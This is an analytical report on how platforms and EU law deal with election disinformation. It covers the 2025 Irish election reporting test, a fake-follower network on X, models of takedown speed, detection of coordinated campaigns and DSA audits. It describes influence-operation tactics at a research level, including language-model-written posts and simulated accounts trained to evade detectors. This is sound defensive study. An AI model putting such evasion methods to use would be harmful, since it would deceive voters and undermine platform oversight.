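Ireland elected a president on 24 October 2025. For about five weeks around the vote, researchers at EDMO Ireland, part of a European network of disinformation researchers co-funded by the EU, reported posts and accounts to five platforms and recorded the response. They used the Rapid Response System, a priority channel that signatories of the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation open during elections. The companies had agreed to review reports quickly but did not have to act on them. X left the code in 2023 and took no part. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) reports the results.

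| Type of item | Reported | Platform acted |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal on polling day, mainly photos of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence | 2 | 2 |
| Political advertising | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 177 | 87 |

The overall rate of 49% combines two very different rates. Irish law forbids people to publish how they voted before the polls close, and platforms removed or blocked all 49 items of this kind. They acted on only 38 of the other 128 items, or 30%. A photo of a ballot takes seconds to recognise and is plainly illegal, but assessing a claim that the government has barred candidates from standing requires knowledge of how Irish nominations work. O'Brien and Culloty report that the companies' representatives often seemed unfamiliar with the election.

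TikTok took 12 of the 13 actions on disinformation and Instagram took the other. Facebook acted on none of 26 items, YouTube on none of 13 and LinkedIn on none of five. Five posts on TikTok made essentially the same false claim about banned candidates. TikTok removed one, left four up and could not explain the difference. Six items on Meta's platforms carried versions of an invented quotation attributed to a High Court judge, and Meta left them up even though its Irish fact-checking partner had debunked the quotation.

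Takedown worked better against one of the most dangerous fakes. Three days before the vote, a YouTube account called "RTENewsAI" posted a video in the style of the national broadcaster that showed an AI-generated likeness of one candidate announcing her withdrawal. YouTube closed the account quickly after the researchers reported it. But the account had apparently been active since early September, and O'Brien and Culloty found no evidence that any platform scanned for AI-generated content in advance.

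Response times were not the main problem. TikTok answered in six hours on average, Meta in eight and LinkedIn in about 20, but a post stays online if the platform refuses to remove it, however quickly it answers. Moderators also assessed each item without considering the account behind it or that account's history. Several people whom TikTok had banned opened new accounts almost immediately, and two of them still appeared to be active six months later. A coordinated network would benefit from both weaknesses, because its individual posts look harmless and its accounts are easy to replace.

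The test has limits. The researchers chose the items and judged that each one broke a platform's terms, so when a company refused, it may have read its rules differently rather than ignored them. They looked only at public posts, and 177 items are too few to rank platforms reliably. The results also provide little evidence about covert campaigns, since many of the items came from real people who believed, or at least wanted to spread, what they posted.

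### The same network in three elections

A second test comes closer to an influence operation. Before and after the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the broadcaster RTL and Trollrensics, a Dutch firm that investigates troll farms, mapped who was retweeting popular political posts on X. They identified over 550 fake accounts, at least 225 of them traceable to Nigeria, that mostly boosted far-right and anti-establishment content. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026) describes what happened next. Voltsichina works for Alliance4Europe, a non-profit that campaigns against disinformation, and van der Noordaa works for Trollrensics. Two Dutch foundations paid for the project.

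In the spring of 2026, around the Hungarian election, some of the same accounts followed accounts that supported Russia or the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. They posted little and mostly followed other accounts, on the theory that X's recommendation system treats having many followers as a sign of popularity and shows the account to more real users. The researchers studied 21 Hungarian accounts and counted 1,770 followers whom X located in West Africa and parts of Asia, 1,040 of them in Nigeria. One Hungarian account had 6,461 followers, of whom 744 were identifiably Hungarian.

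This technique avoids most of the takedown procedure. An account that follows 2,000 people and posts nothing has published no illegal content, and a voter has nothing to report. Moderators can find such accounts only by looking for patterns among them, as the researchers did.

By September 2026 the network had moved on to Sweden. InternetUA's Ukrainian news item *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів, що раніше діяли у Нідерландах* (2026) summarises the two organisations' Swedish report. They found 8,505 accounts based in Benin that matched the network's pattern, most of which followed only or almost only Swedish users. Van der Noordaa estimated that the whole network had at least 80,000 accounts. The researchers thought it was probably commercial infrastructure that anyone could hire, and they reported that X had restricted, deleted or suspended fewer than 1% of the accounts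 they had documented earlier.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Voltsichina and van der Noordaa's earlier report that X began suspending "a portion" of the Dutch accounts within weeks, though most stayed active. One per cent of 550 is five or six accounts. The lower figure may refer to a larger pool that includes the Hungarian followers, or X may have restored some accounts, but the summary gives no explanation. Outsiders also cannot see whether X stopped counting the fake followers in its recommendations, which would defeat the network without any suspensions. X can remove accounts in bulk when it chooses, as it did with the network of about 200,000 in August 2026.

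The evidence that the accounts were part of a political operation is also weaker than the evidence that they were fake. The largest group of Nigerian followers in Hungary impersonated celebrities. Dozens of accounts posed as Elon Musk, and others posed as his mother. Fraudsters also use such accounts, and may follow thousands of strangers to find victims. The Dutch domestic intelligence agency said that it had no evidence of a large state-sponsored campaign against the Netherlands, although several independent experts thought Russian involvement probable. Nobody has measured whether the followers changed what real users saw. The network's methods also do not require generative AI. If X is slow to remove crude accounts with identical biographies, it will probably be slower to remove the well-written ones that a generative model can produce.

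An operator may lose little from a deletion, as another operation on X shows. In Matryoshka, a Russian campaign that also targeted the Swedish election, some accounts publish a post, others boost it, and many go dormant after a single use, according to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*. Suspending an account its owner has already abandoned removes the post but does not hinder the next one.

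### When removal hits real people

Both field tests measured what platforms left up. Critics of the DSA worry at least as much about platforms removing lawful speech. A platform risks liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content online, but deleting a lawful post usually only annoys one user. A cautious company will therefore delete doubtful posts.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, looked for evidence of this in comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. It reported in *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) that between 87.5% and 99.7% of these comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform.

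These figures don't show that the law caused the deletions. Outside observers can't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the author deleted a comment. Platforms also remove spam and insults that no law forbids, and most users would want them to. Because the figures cover only deleted comments, they don't show how likely a lawful comment is to be deleted, which is what someone deciding whether to post would need to know.

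Others object to who does the reporting. Gript, an Irish news site, relays a US congressional panel's complaint that platforms were pressured to cooperate with "left-wing NGOs and biased fact-checkers" around Irish elections. In the 2025 test, at least, the researchers had little power over the outcome, since platforms rejected 72 of their 85 reports of disinformation. A partisan group could still skew moderation by choosing which posts to report, even if each report were accurate.

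With automated detection of fake accounts, the risk to real people comes from arithmetic rather than bias. Suppose that 1% of a platform's accounts are inauthentic, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. Out of 10,000 accounts, 100 are inauthentic and 9,900 are genuine. The detector flags 95 inauthentic accounts and 198 genuine ones, so the share of flags that are right is

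95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%.

Only about one in three flagged accounts is fake. Genuine accounts outnumber fake ones by 99 to one, so the detector flags more genuine accounts than fake ones, even though it catches most fakes and rarely flags a genuine account. If X's 115.1 million monthly users in the EU each had one account and the same rates held, the detector would flag about 2.3 million real people.

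The 1% share of fake accounts is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If a platform first picks out a suspicious cluster, such as accounts that signed up from the same few devices, perhaps half of them are fake. About 98% of the same detector's flags would then be right. A lower error rate also helps. For nine flags in ten to be right across the whole platform, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine account in 900, instead of one in 50. A second check cuts errors sharply, but only if it uses different evidence. A human moderator who reads the same posts as the software may suspect the same retired teacher.

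The teacher could appeal, but if the platform suspended her ten days before the referendum and then rejected her complaint, a dispute body could take 90 days to rule in her favour, long after the vote. Instead of suspending flagged accounts, the platform could ask their owners to confirm a phone number before it recommends their posts to strangers. The teacher could do this in a minute, but the contractor would need 400 phone numbers.

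## Can removal keep pace with automated posting?

A phone check slows the contractor only after the platform notices something odd about the 400 accounts. Until then, their posts circulate, and the value of deleting them later depends on how many people have already reacted. Two research groups have quantified this using different methods and reached rather different answers.

### How quickly a post does its work

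Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model an online discussion as a self-exciting process, which statisticians also call a Hawkes process. Some posts appear spontaneously. Each post then makes further posts more likely for a while, because people reply to it or share it, and those reactions attract reactions of their own. Four quantities describe what happens when a platform steps in:

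- Potential harm (n∗) is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly triggers if it stays online. It resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease. In the model it is always below one, so every chain of reactions eventually dies out.
- Half-life is the time a post takes to collect half of its direct reactions.
- Reaction time (Δ) is the time between publication and removal.
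- Harm reduction (χ) is the share of harmful posts that removal prevents, counting reactions to reactions.

Reactions come quickly at first and then ever more slowly, with a long tail. Two parameters set the pace: c, a short wait before people start to react, and θ, which is larger when people forget a post sooner. The expected number of direct reactions before removal is

n∗_Δ = n∗ × [1 − (c / (c + Δ))^θ]

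and the harm reduction is

χ = (n∗ − n∗_Δ) / (1 − n∗_Δ)

The second formula comes from adding up generations of posts. If one post triggers 0.75 others on average, those trigger 0.75² ≈ 0.56 more, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including the first. Removal lowers the average from n∗ to n∗_Δ, and χ compares the two totals. The calculation assumes that the platform also finds every harmful follow-up and deletes it after the same delay.

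Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to Twitter posts from the second half of 2022. Under the hashtag #climatescam, which people used to dispute climate change, the median potential harm was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes. They set c at 30 seconds, and because the half-life equals c × (2^(1/θ) − 1), θ must be about 0.25.

Suppose the platform removes each post after 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. Then c / (c + Δ) is 0.5 / 1,440.5, and raising that to the power of 0.25 gives about 0.136. In other words, 86% of the direct reactions have already happened. That makes n∗_Δ about 0.648, and

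χ = (0.75 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) ≈ 29%

Removal after ten minutes prevents 58% of the posts, removal after one hour 47%, and removal after a day 29%. Only 14% of the direct reactions are still to come after a day, but removal prevents a larger share of the posts because each prevented reaction would have triggered others.

Schneider and Rizoiu present the 24-hour limit as a requirement of EU law, but the DSA contains no fixed deadline. The error does not affect their mathematics, though it means that the 29% describes a hypothetical rule, which platforms would have to meet for every harmful post.

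The result also varies by topic. For #americafirst, with a potential harm of 0.44 and a half-life of about 14 minutes, removal after 24 hours prevents only 13% of the harm. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore suggest that people who flag content concentrate on posts with a potential harm above 0.8, where removal can still prevent more than half of the harm. That is a sensible way to use limited human effort, but it suits the forged ministry memo better than the 400 residents, whose complaints about turbines may each get only a few replies.

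### What it costs to start again

Removal shortens the chain of reactions to a post but does not reduce the number of first posts, which the model treats as given. A person may not replace a removed post, whereas an automated operation can simply publish another. Schneider and Rizoiu do not examine this response, but their formulas make it easy to estimate. To restore the original total number of posts, the operator has to multiply the number of first posts by (1 − n∗_Δ) / (1 − n∗).

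The table applies this to 100 first posts using the #climatescam values. The last two columns are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

| Removal after | Harm reduction (χ) | Total posts from 100 first posts | First posts needed to reach 400 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 400 | 100 |
| 24 hours | 29% | 284 | 141 |
| One hour | 47% | 210 | 190 |
| Ten minutes | 58% | 167 | 240 |
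| Instantly | 75% | 100 | 400 |

The operator needs about 1.4 times as many first posts if the platform removes them after a day, 2.4 times as many if it removes them after ten minutes, and four times as many if removal is instant. A fourfold increase would noticeably add to the work of a team of paid writers, but a generative model could produce the extra posts in a few minutes.

But the calculation counts posts rather than readers, so it overstates the operator's success when removal is fast. Four hundred posts that are removed instantly have no audience. If only the reactions that other people add are counted, the operator needs 1.6 times as many first posts to offset removal after a day, 2.7 times as many for removal after an hour and 4.5 times as many for removal after ten minutes. No number of posts can offset instant removal. Speed therefore does help against automation, but only if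 the platform is very fast, because an operator can easily post enough to offset removal after a day.

The estimate also assumes that the extra posts come from accounts with as many followers as the originals. In the model, accounts with more followers draw more reactions, and followers are harder to replace than text. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, puts the average price of a fake account at 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X and 8.6 on Facebook. At those prices, 400 new X accounts would cost €5.20, but they would lack the three months of football chat.

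The model also rests on the assumption that reactions come from people who saw the post, so they stop when the post disappears. But if the 400 residents reply to one another, the operator controls some of the reactions and can move the conversation under another post after a takedown.

### How long posts stay online

Platforms are currently far from removing posts within ten minutes. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, measured how long illegal posts lasted on five platforms. They took the statements of reasons from 2024 in which platforms cited illegality as the ground, and compared the date of each post with the date of the decision. They summarised the results by fitting a curve in which a platform removes the same proportion of the remaining posts each day.

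| Platform | Statements | Average delay (days) | Half of the posts gone after (days) | Still online after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 | 21 | 64% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 | 60 | 85% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 | 94 | 90% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 | 198 | 95% |

The last two columns come from the fitted curve. For Facebook, the curve implies that nearly two-thirds of illegal posts published two weeks before a referendum would still be online on polling day.

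These averages combine very different material. About 92% of YouTube's statements concern copyright, so its 286-day average is a poor guide to delays for political content. YouTube averaged 12 days for hate speech and TikTok 10, but TikTok averaged 47 days for posts it classed as threats to national security. The sample also covers only a small part of moderation, because platforms seldom cite a law. It includes only posts that a platform eventually removed and leaves out those nobody has found, so the true delays are longer.

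Truong and colleagues then studied how such delays affect the spread of a post. They used an agent-based model, which simulates many users who follow simple rules. It has about 10,000 accounts, linked by a follower network derived from Twitter data, with roughly 180 connections each. At every step, a user may publish a new message, share one from their feed or do nothing, and users prefer to share messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About one new message in a hundred is illegal. The simulated platform removes each illegal message from every feed with a fixed probability per step, which the researchers set to match a chosen average delay. They ran the simulation 70 times for each setting and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

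When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, its views and the number of users who saw it by between 95% and 100%. With an average delay of one day, views and the number of users reached fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made no difference. TikTok and Facebook remove content quickly enough for removal to have some effect, but the other three platforms do not.

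### Why the two models disagree

For removal after about a day, the Hawkes model gives a 29% reduction in harm and the simulation gives 60%. Only a small part of this gap comes from how they treat delay. The Hawkes model keeps every post up for exactly 24 hours, while the simulation uses random delays that average 24 hours, so half of the posts are gone after about 17 hours and some almost immediately. Giving the Hawkes model random delays with the same average raises its harm reduction only to about 33%.

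The speed of the conversation matters more. The Hawkes estimate comes from Twitter arguments in which half the reactions arrive within minutes. The simulation bases its users' activity on daily averages, so messages circulate for days and a removal on the first day is still early. The measures also differ. Schneider and Rizoiu count posts, including the first one, which no removal can prevent, while Truong and colleagues count views and viewers, which can fall to nearly zero.

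Neither figure therefore holds for one-day delays in general. The typical half-life of a post, which Schneider and Rizoiu take from an earlier survey, is 24 minutes on Twitter (now X), 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. Deleting a post the next morning achieves little in a quarrel on X, but it could still keep a YouTube video from most of its audience. In both models, the first hours matter most.

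Both models also leave out how users respond to removal. Users in the simulation post illegal messages at the same rate however often the platform removes them, though Truong and colleagues acknowledge that real users change their behaviour, perhaps by posting less when removal gets faster. This is plausible for people who fear losing an account or breaking the law. An operator with replacement accounts may instead post more, as in the replacement calculation, so both models probably overstate what removal achieves against a determined, automated campaign.

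### What a deadline can change

Before the DSA, Germany, Austria and France all tried to speed up removal by law, with a 24-hour deadline for obviously illegal content. The French law never took full effect because the Constitutional Council struck down its deadline in 2020. The judges found that deciding what is illegal often takes an assessment, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a court. Fines for lateness would also give platforms another reason to delete doubtful posts.

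Even a strict deadline can only cover the time after someone reports a post to the platform. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms already act fast at that stage. The platforms' 2024 transparency reports give a median of less than 24 hours between notice and action. The Irish election test also found that platforms answered reports quickly. If posts still stay up for weeks, most of the delay must come before anyone reports them.

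Platforms could do more before they receive a notice, and they say they do. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's disinformation code, states that of the videos that broke its integrity rules in the second half of 2025, TikTok removed over 98% before anyone reported them. Like all removal data, this percentage covers only what the platform found, and it does not show how many people had already watched the videos.

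Truong and colleagues propose two changes that fit this problem better than a deadline. Platforms could record in the Transparency Database when they first learned of a post, which would let outsiders distinguish slow detection from slow decisions. They could also show a doubtful post to fewer people while reviewing it, instead of deleting it. A day of reduced reach would harm the teacher who hates turbines less than a wrongful deletion, and it could remove much of what the forger gains from the memo's first day online.

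### Recognising accounts that vary their text

AI-run campaigns are hard to find by judging single posts. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text with an accuracy of 50–52%, barely better than guessing, and describes automated detection as unreliable for short texts. Detectors therefore look for relationships between accounts, but it is unclear which signals remain when every account writes differently.

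Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform belong to a covert campaign, so they cannot easily measure how well a detector works. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this by creating their own campaigns. They collected just over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. A language model then wrote posts for groups of five to 20 invented channels, mixing ordinary news commentary with a fictional claim. The researchers added these posts to the real data on their own computers and published nothing on Telegram.

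Detectors that look for one visible pattern, such as identical wording or simultaneous posting, caught campaigns that had the pattern and missed the rest. Comparing the meaning of messages worked much better and identified every campaign that pushed its message hard, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. So varied wording alone does not hide a campaign. Quiet campaigns were much harder to detect. Of the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious, on average at most one belonged to the campaign.

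A platform could lower the threshold to catch the quiet campaign channels, but it would then flag more genuine ones. In the hardest case, a setting that caught 80% of the campaign channels also flagged 17% of the genuine ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were tiny (there were eight Israeli channels), so the exact rates mean little. The explanation, that channels relaying the same news agencies resemble a coordinated campaign, is more reliable. A village association whose members all share the same leaflet against wind turbines would have the same problem.

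Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which language models ran the ordinary channels, and every detector failed on it. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels do, so a campaign could not stand out. This result is mainly a warning to people who test detectors in simulations, but the same problem could arise on real platforms if many people start to write their posts with the same few models.

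Detectors also have to recognise operators that were not in their training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested this on 20 campaigns that Twitter exposed between 2018 and 2021. They scored detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching operators and penalises false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5 in their tests. Detectors trained on one state's operations scored 0.84 to 0.92 on that state's operations but 0.52 to 0.55 on another's, because they had mostly learned one operator's habits.

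Tian and Rizoiu then trained simulated accounts and a detector against each other in alternating rounds. The accounts started from the behaviour of real campaigns and learned to attract attention, avoid detection or do both. The resulting detector scored 0.81 on unfamiliar operators, against 0.79 for the best existing method in the comparison and 0.62 for a detector trained only on the archived campaigns. Against accounts that adapt, the new detector missed 15% instead of 43%.

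It also wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary accounts. If 1% of a platform's accounts were fake, as in the earlier example, only about 8% of the accounts it flagged would be fake. The ordinary accounts in the test resembled the campaigns in topic and activity, so the false-alarm rate across a whole platform may be lower. Even so, such a score alone would not justify suspending an account, but a platform could use it to choose which accounts a person reviews first.

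Simulated accounts that learned only to chase attention became easier to catch, because they drifted towards the rapid, emotional resharing that detectors already associate with campaigns. An operator who needs a large audience within two weeks is therefore under pressure to behave conspicuously. This helps platforms but does not guarantee detection, since some simulated accounts gained attention and stayed hidden.

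Detecting coordination takes time because the evidence builds up as accounts act. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that analysis of whole campaigns is often retrospective and hard to use in real time. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic continuously, with public audits, but they too expect detection to make operations more expensive and riskier rather than stop them all. They add that real grassroots movements also come in bursts, which makes them hard to tell from coordinated agents.

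### Removing the whole network

Deleting a post leaves the account free to publish another. Taking down a network removes its accounts along with their followers and history, so it reduces the supply of first posts, which is fixed in the Hawkes model. There seems to be no controlled comparison of how long the two kinds of removal last. The evidence consists of counts, companies' own reports and one purchase experiment.

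Platforms can remove crude networks in bulk. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) traces 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X, of which X had suspended 710,595, or 96.8%. The suspended accounts were newer and posted on more rigid schedules than those that remained. Political claims made up only 0.038% of the posts, so most of the activity was commercial spam. The suspension rate also does not show how long the accounts had operated before X acted.

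Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested seven platforms by buying fake likes, comments, shares and followers for harmless posts of their own. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered them. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed 50.4% of those accounts on average, up from 13% in the 2024 round. X removed 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%.

The improvement is large, but sellers had already delivered about three-quarters of the orders within 72 hours. On Bluesky, all the fake engagement was still visible after four weeks, although the platform had removed more than half of the accounts. To undo an operation's effect, a platform therefore has to remove the fake likes and followers as well as suspend the accounts.

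Determined operators also come back, or were never completely removed. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) lists the removal of another 3,715 YouTube channels in an ongoing investigation of a network linked to China, and describes the findings as consistent with its previous reports. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) records 147 more China-linked channels in January. Investigators can keep finding the accounts, but removing thousands of them has not ended the activity. Without viewing figures, it is impossible to know whether the removals keep the audiences of these operations small.

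Removal seems to work better when it comes early. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), an Iranian operation began to target English-speaking audiences in the summer of 2025, and Meta disrupted it in the last quarter of the year, before it had built an authentic audience. If Meta's own assessment of the audience is right, detection within several months was fast enough, because the operation was still building up its accounts and had gained little from them.

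The same would be true of the wind-power operation. If the platform deletes the 400 fake residents shortly before the memo appears, the contractor loses three months of preparation and has about two weeks to build new identities. The replacement accounts cost a few euros, but they have no followers or posting history. If the platform acts a week after the memo appears, much of the audience has already seen it. The best time to remove the network is therefore while the accounts are still posting about football and the weather, but at that stage no single post would give anyone a reason to report them.

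## What must large platforms assess, and what did the first audits find?

To stop the 400 fake residents while they are still chatting about football, a platform's staff must work out beforehand how someone could register so many accounts, build up their followers and get their posts in front of strangers. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to do this every year, and Article 37 requires them to hire an outside auditor to check it. The companies published their reports in late 2024, late 2025 and recent weeks, although some of the 2026 documents are still missing.

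### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the DSA requires large platforms to assess four kinds of systemic risk, one of which covers civic discourse and elections. A platform must examine how its recommender systems (which choose what each user sees), moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and use of data may cause or worsen these risks. It must also analyse how "intentional manipulation" of the service affects them, including through inauthentic use and automated exploitation, and the 400 fake residents would count as both.

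In the wind-power case, the network's staff would have to ask, for example, whether the recommender would show an account's posts to strangers after only three months of small talk. Article 34 also requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences, so they should ask whether anyone on the moderation team could recognise a forged memo from that country's ministry.

Article 35 requires measures that fit the risks the company has found. These can include changing the design of a feature, testing and adapting the recommender, adjusting the advertising systems, working more closely with trusted flaggers and marking deepfakes prominently.

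The company chooses and pays its auditor, a conflict of interest that Article 37 tries to limit. An auditor may not have sold the company other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not.

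Under Article 42, the company sends all the documents to the Commission and its national regulator, and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The public version may omit confidential information and details that could weaken the security of the service. Outsiders have trouble getting any of the documents before publication. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration when the Commission applied a general presumption of secrecy to a request for one risk assessment, and recommended that it consider the document individually.

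The cycle is slow for anyone outside the company. TikTok's latest figures cover April 2025 to March 2026 and became public towards the end of 2026, so the oldest events in them were about 20 months old. The network of fake followers on X was active in three national elections in less time than that. A company has its own data from the start, but the public sees its risk assessments only with the yearly reports, even those required before it launches a risky feature.

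Audits of newly designated services take even longer to appear. The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, so its first audit report could appear as late as March 2028.

### What an audit opinion covers

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed audit rules. For each duty in the DSA, the auditor must reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. "Positive with comments" still means that the company complied, and the comments concern matters such as better record-keeping. The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute confidence.

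The conclusions then feed into an overall opinion, which gives a poor idea of how a company handles any particular risk. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts negative overall opinions for 16 of 19 services in 2024 and 19 of 23 in 2025. Yet only 11% and 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative. One failure can decide the overall result, so a platform can fail its audit because it informs users too late about decisions on their notices, and still pass on elections. (KPMG, an accounting firm, is itself TikTok's auditor and has an interest in the market for these audits.)

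An audit's findings also depend on the criteria the auditor uses. The regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose the network in the wind-power case aims to review every account flagged by its detector within 24 hours. An auditor could confirm that it meets this target without learning how many fake accounts the detector misses.

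Auditors have a right of access to the company's data, staff, premises and test environments. The regulation mentions sandbox tests, data scraping and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to defeat the system. It also advises auditors to take account of any high incidence of inauthentic use in disinformation campaigns. An auditor could therefore legally test whether 400 fake residents would get past the sign-up process.

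### Elections and fake accounts in the 2024 reports

The 19 services that the Commission designated in 2023 published their documents in late 2024. Some companies released their 2024 assessment, and others released only the one from 2023 (Bernard, 2025, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*).

Most of the companies described the risk to elections as coming from hostile outsiders. X wrote that "bad actors may stay a step ahead" of its controls. Meta added a category, "Deceptive and Misleading", for conduct intended to deceive or defraud users. TikTok gave elections and civic discourse eight pages, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

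*Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) analysed the reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X for two advocacy organisations, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy. Looking back in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), the two organisations complain that the companies concentrated on disinformation at election time and said little about influencers, political advertising, wrongful removal of political posts or organised campaigns against civil society groups. The companies described their recommender systems only in general terms. They listed many countermeasures but offered little evidence that any of them worked, and gave too little detail about the size and resources of the teams responsible.

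The complaint about "bad actors" needs some qualification, because influence operations do have bad actors behind them and companies are right to take hostile outsiders seriously. But these operations also need the platform to carry their messages. A report that describes fake followers like those on X, but not how much weight the recommender gives to follower counts, omits what determines whether the technique works.

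Companies generally rate a risk twice, with and without countermeasures. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, compares their severity scales. Google used no scale, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. A "medium" risk on one platform therefore has no clear equivalent on another.

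Facebook, for example, put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before countermeasures, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After countermeasures, all three were at tier 2. It is just as likely that the scale is too coarse to show anything useful as that Facebook's measures are very effective against child abuse material and achieve nothing against intellectual property infringement.

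### What the auditors concluded in 2024

Four firms audited the eight social media platforms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holznagel read most of the reports and quotes some of their conclusions in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

EY's audit of YouTube deals directly with manipulation. EY inspected the reasoning in YouTube's own assessment and determined that the service had "appropriately identified and assessed" how "intentional manipulation of their service" affects its risks. EY based this conclusion on the company's paperwork. Holznagel's impression is that EY checked YouTube's process without forming its own view of the risks or the right measures against them.

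FTI reached a very different conclusion about X. It reported no evidence that X had carried out its risk assessments "in a robust and effective way". This finding covers the assessments as a whole, not just manipulation, but it shows that an auditor can find the same kind of documents inadequate.

EY and KPMG, the auditors of Facebook and TikTok, declined to give a conclusion on the main duties in Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was investigating both platforms. EY explained that the investigation might turn up significant contrary evidence. The public therefore got no independent judgement on whether two of the largest social networks met the duties that cover influence operations.

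Holznagel calls these gaps illegitimate. Nothing in Article 37 exempts a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and an open investigation is, if anything, a reason to audit more closely. FTI audited X's risk management while the Commission was investigating it. The audit firms can partly defend the gaps, because Article 37 recognises that an auditor may be unable to reach an opinion and requires it to explain why. But EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY did not lack access.

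The audits were also weak on recommender systems. In its YouTube report, EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements for TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did compare YouTube's code and documentation with the public description of its recommender and found that the main parameters matched. That tells users the description is accurate, but not whether a network of fake accounts could exploit the system. The Commission has since examined some of these questions itself. In November 2026 it found, provisionally, that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommender draws users into sequences of harmful videos, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

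This is partly because EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law and that Meta would define ambiguous terms. The DSA relies heavily on such terms, including "effective" and "without undue delay", so EY was auditing Meta against Meta's own interpretation of the law.

### Better audits, similar reports

By the 2025 round, 23 services had published audits. KPMG reports that the share of positive conclusions across all duties rose from 72% to 79%.

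| Auditor's conclusion in 2025 | Identifying the risks, Article 34(1) | Examining their causes, including manipulation, Article 34(2) | Reducing the risks, Article 35(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 32% | 41% | 30% |
| Positive with comments | 45% | 36% | 43% |
| Negative | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| No conclusion | 18% | 18% | 17% |

Auditors found 77% of the services compliant with the duty that includes manipulation. The 5% with a negative conclusion must be a single service. The services for which auditors gave no conclusion are again social networks under investigation, where an independent view of influence operations would be most useful.

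The auditors' comments are more informative than their grades. The auditors asked companies to keep better records of how new products and functions affect systemic risk, which is relevant to the only assessment required before a launch. They also found that companies often failed to link their countermeasures to anything measurable.

If anything, the overall opinions became harder to interpret. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

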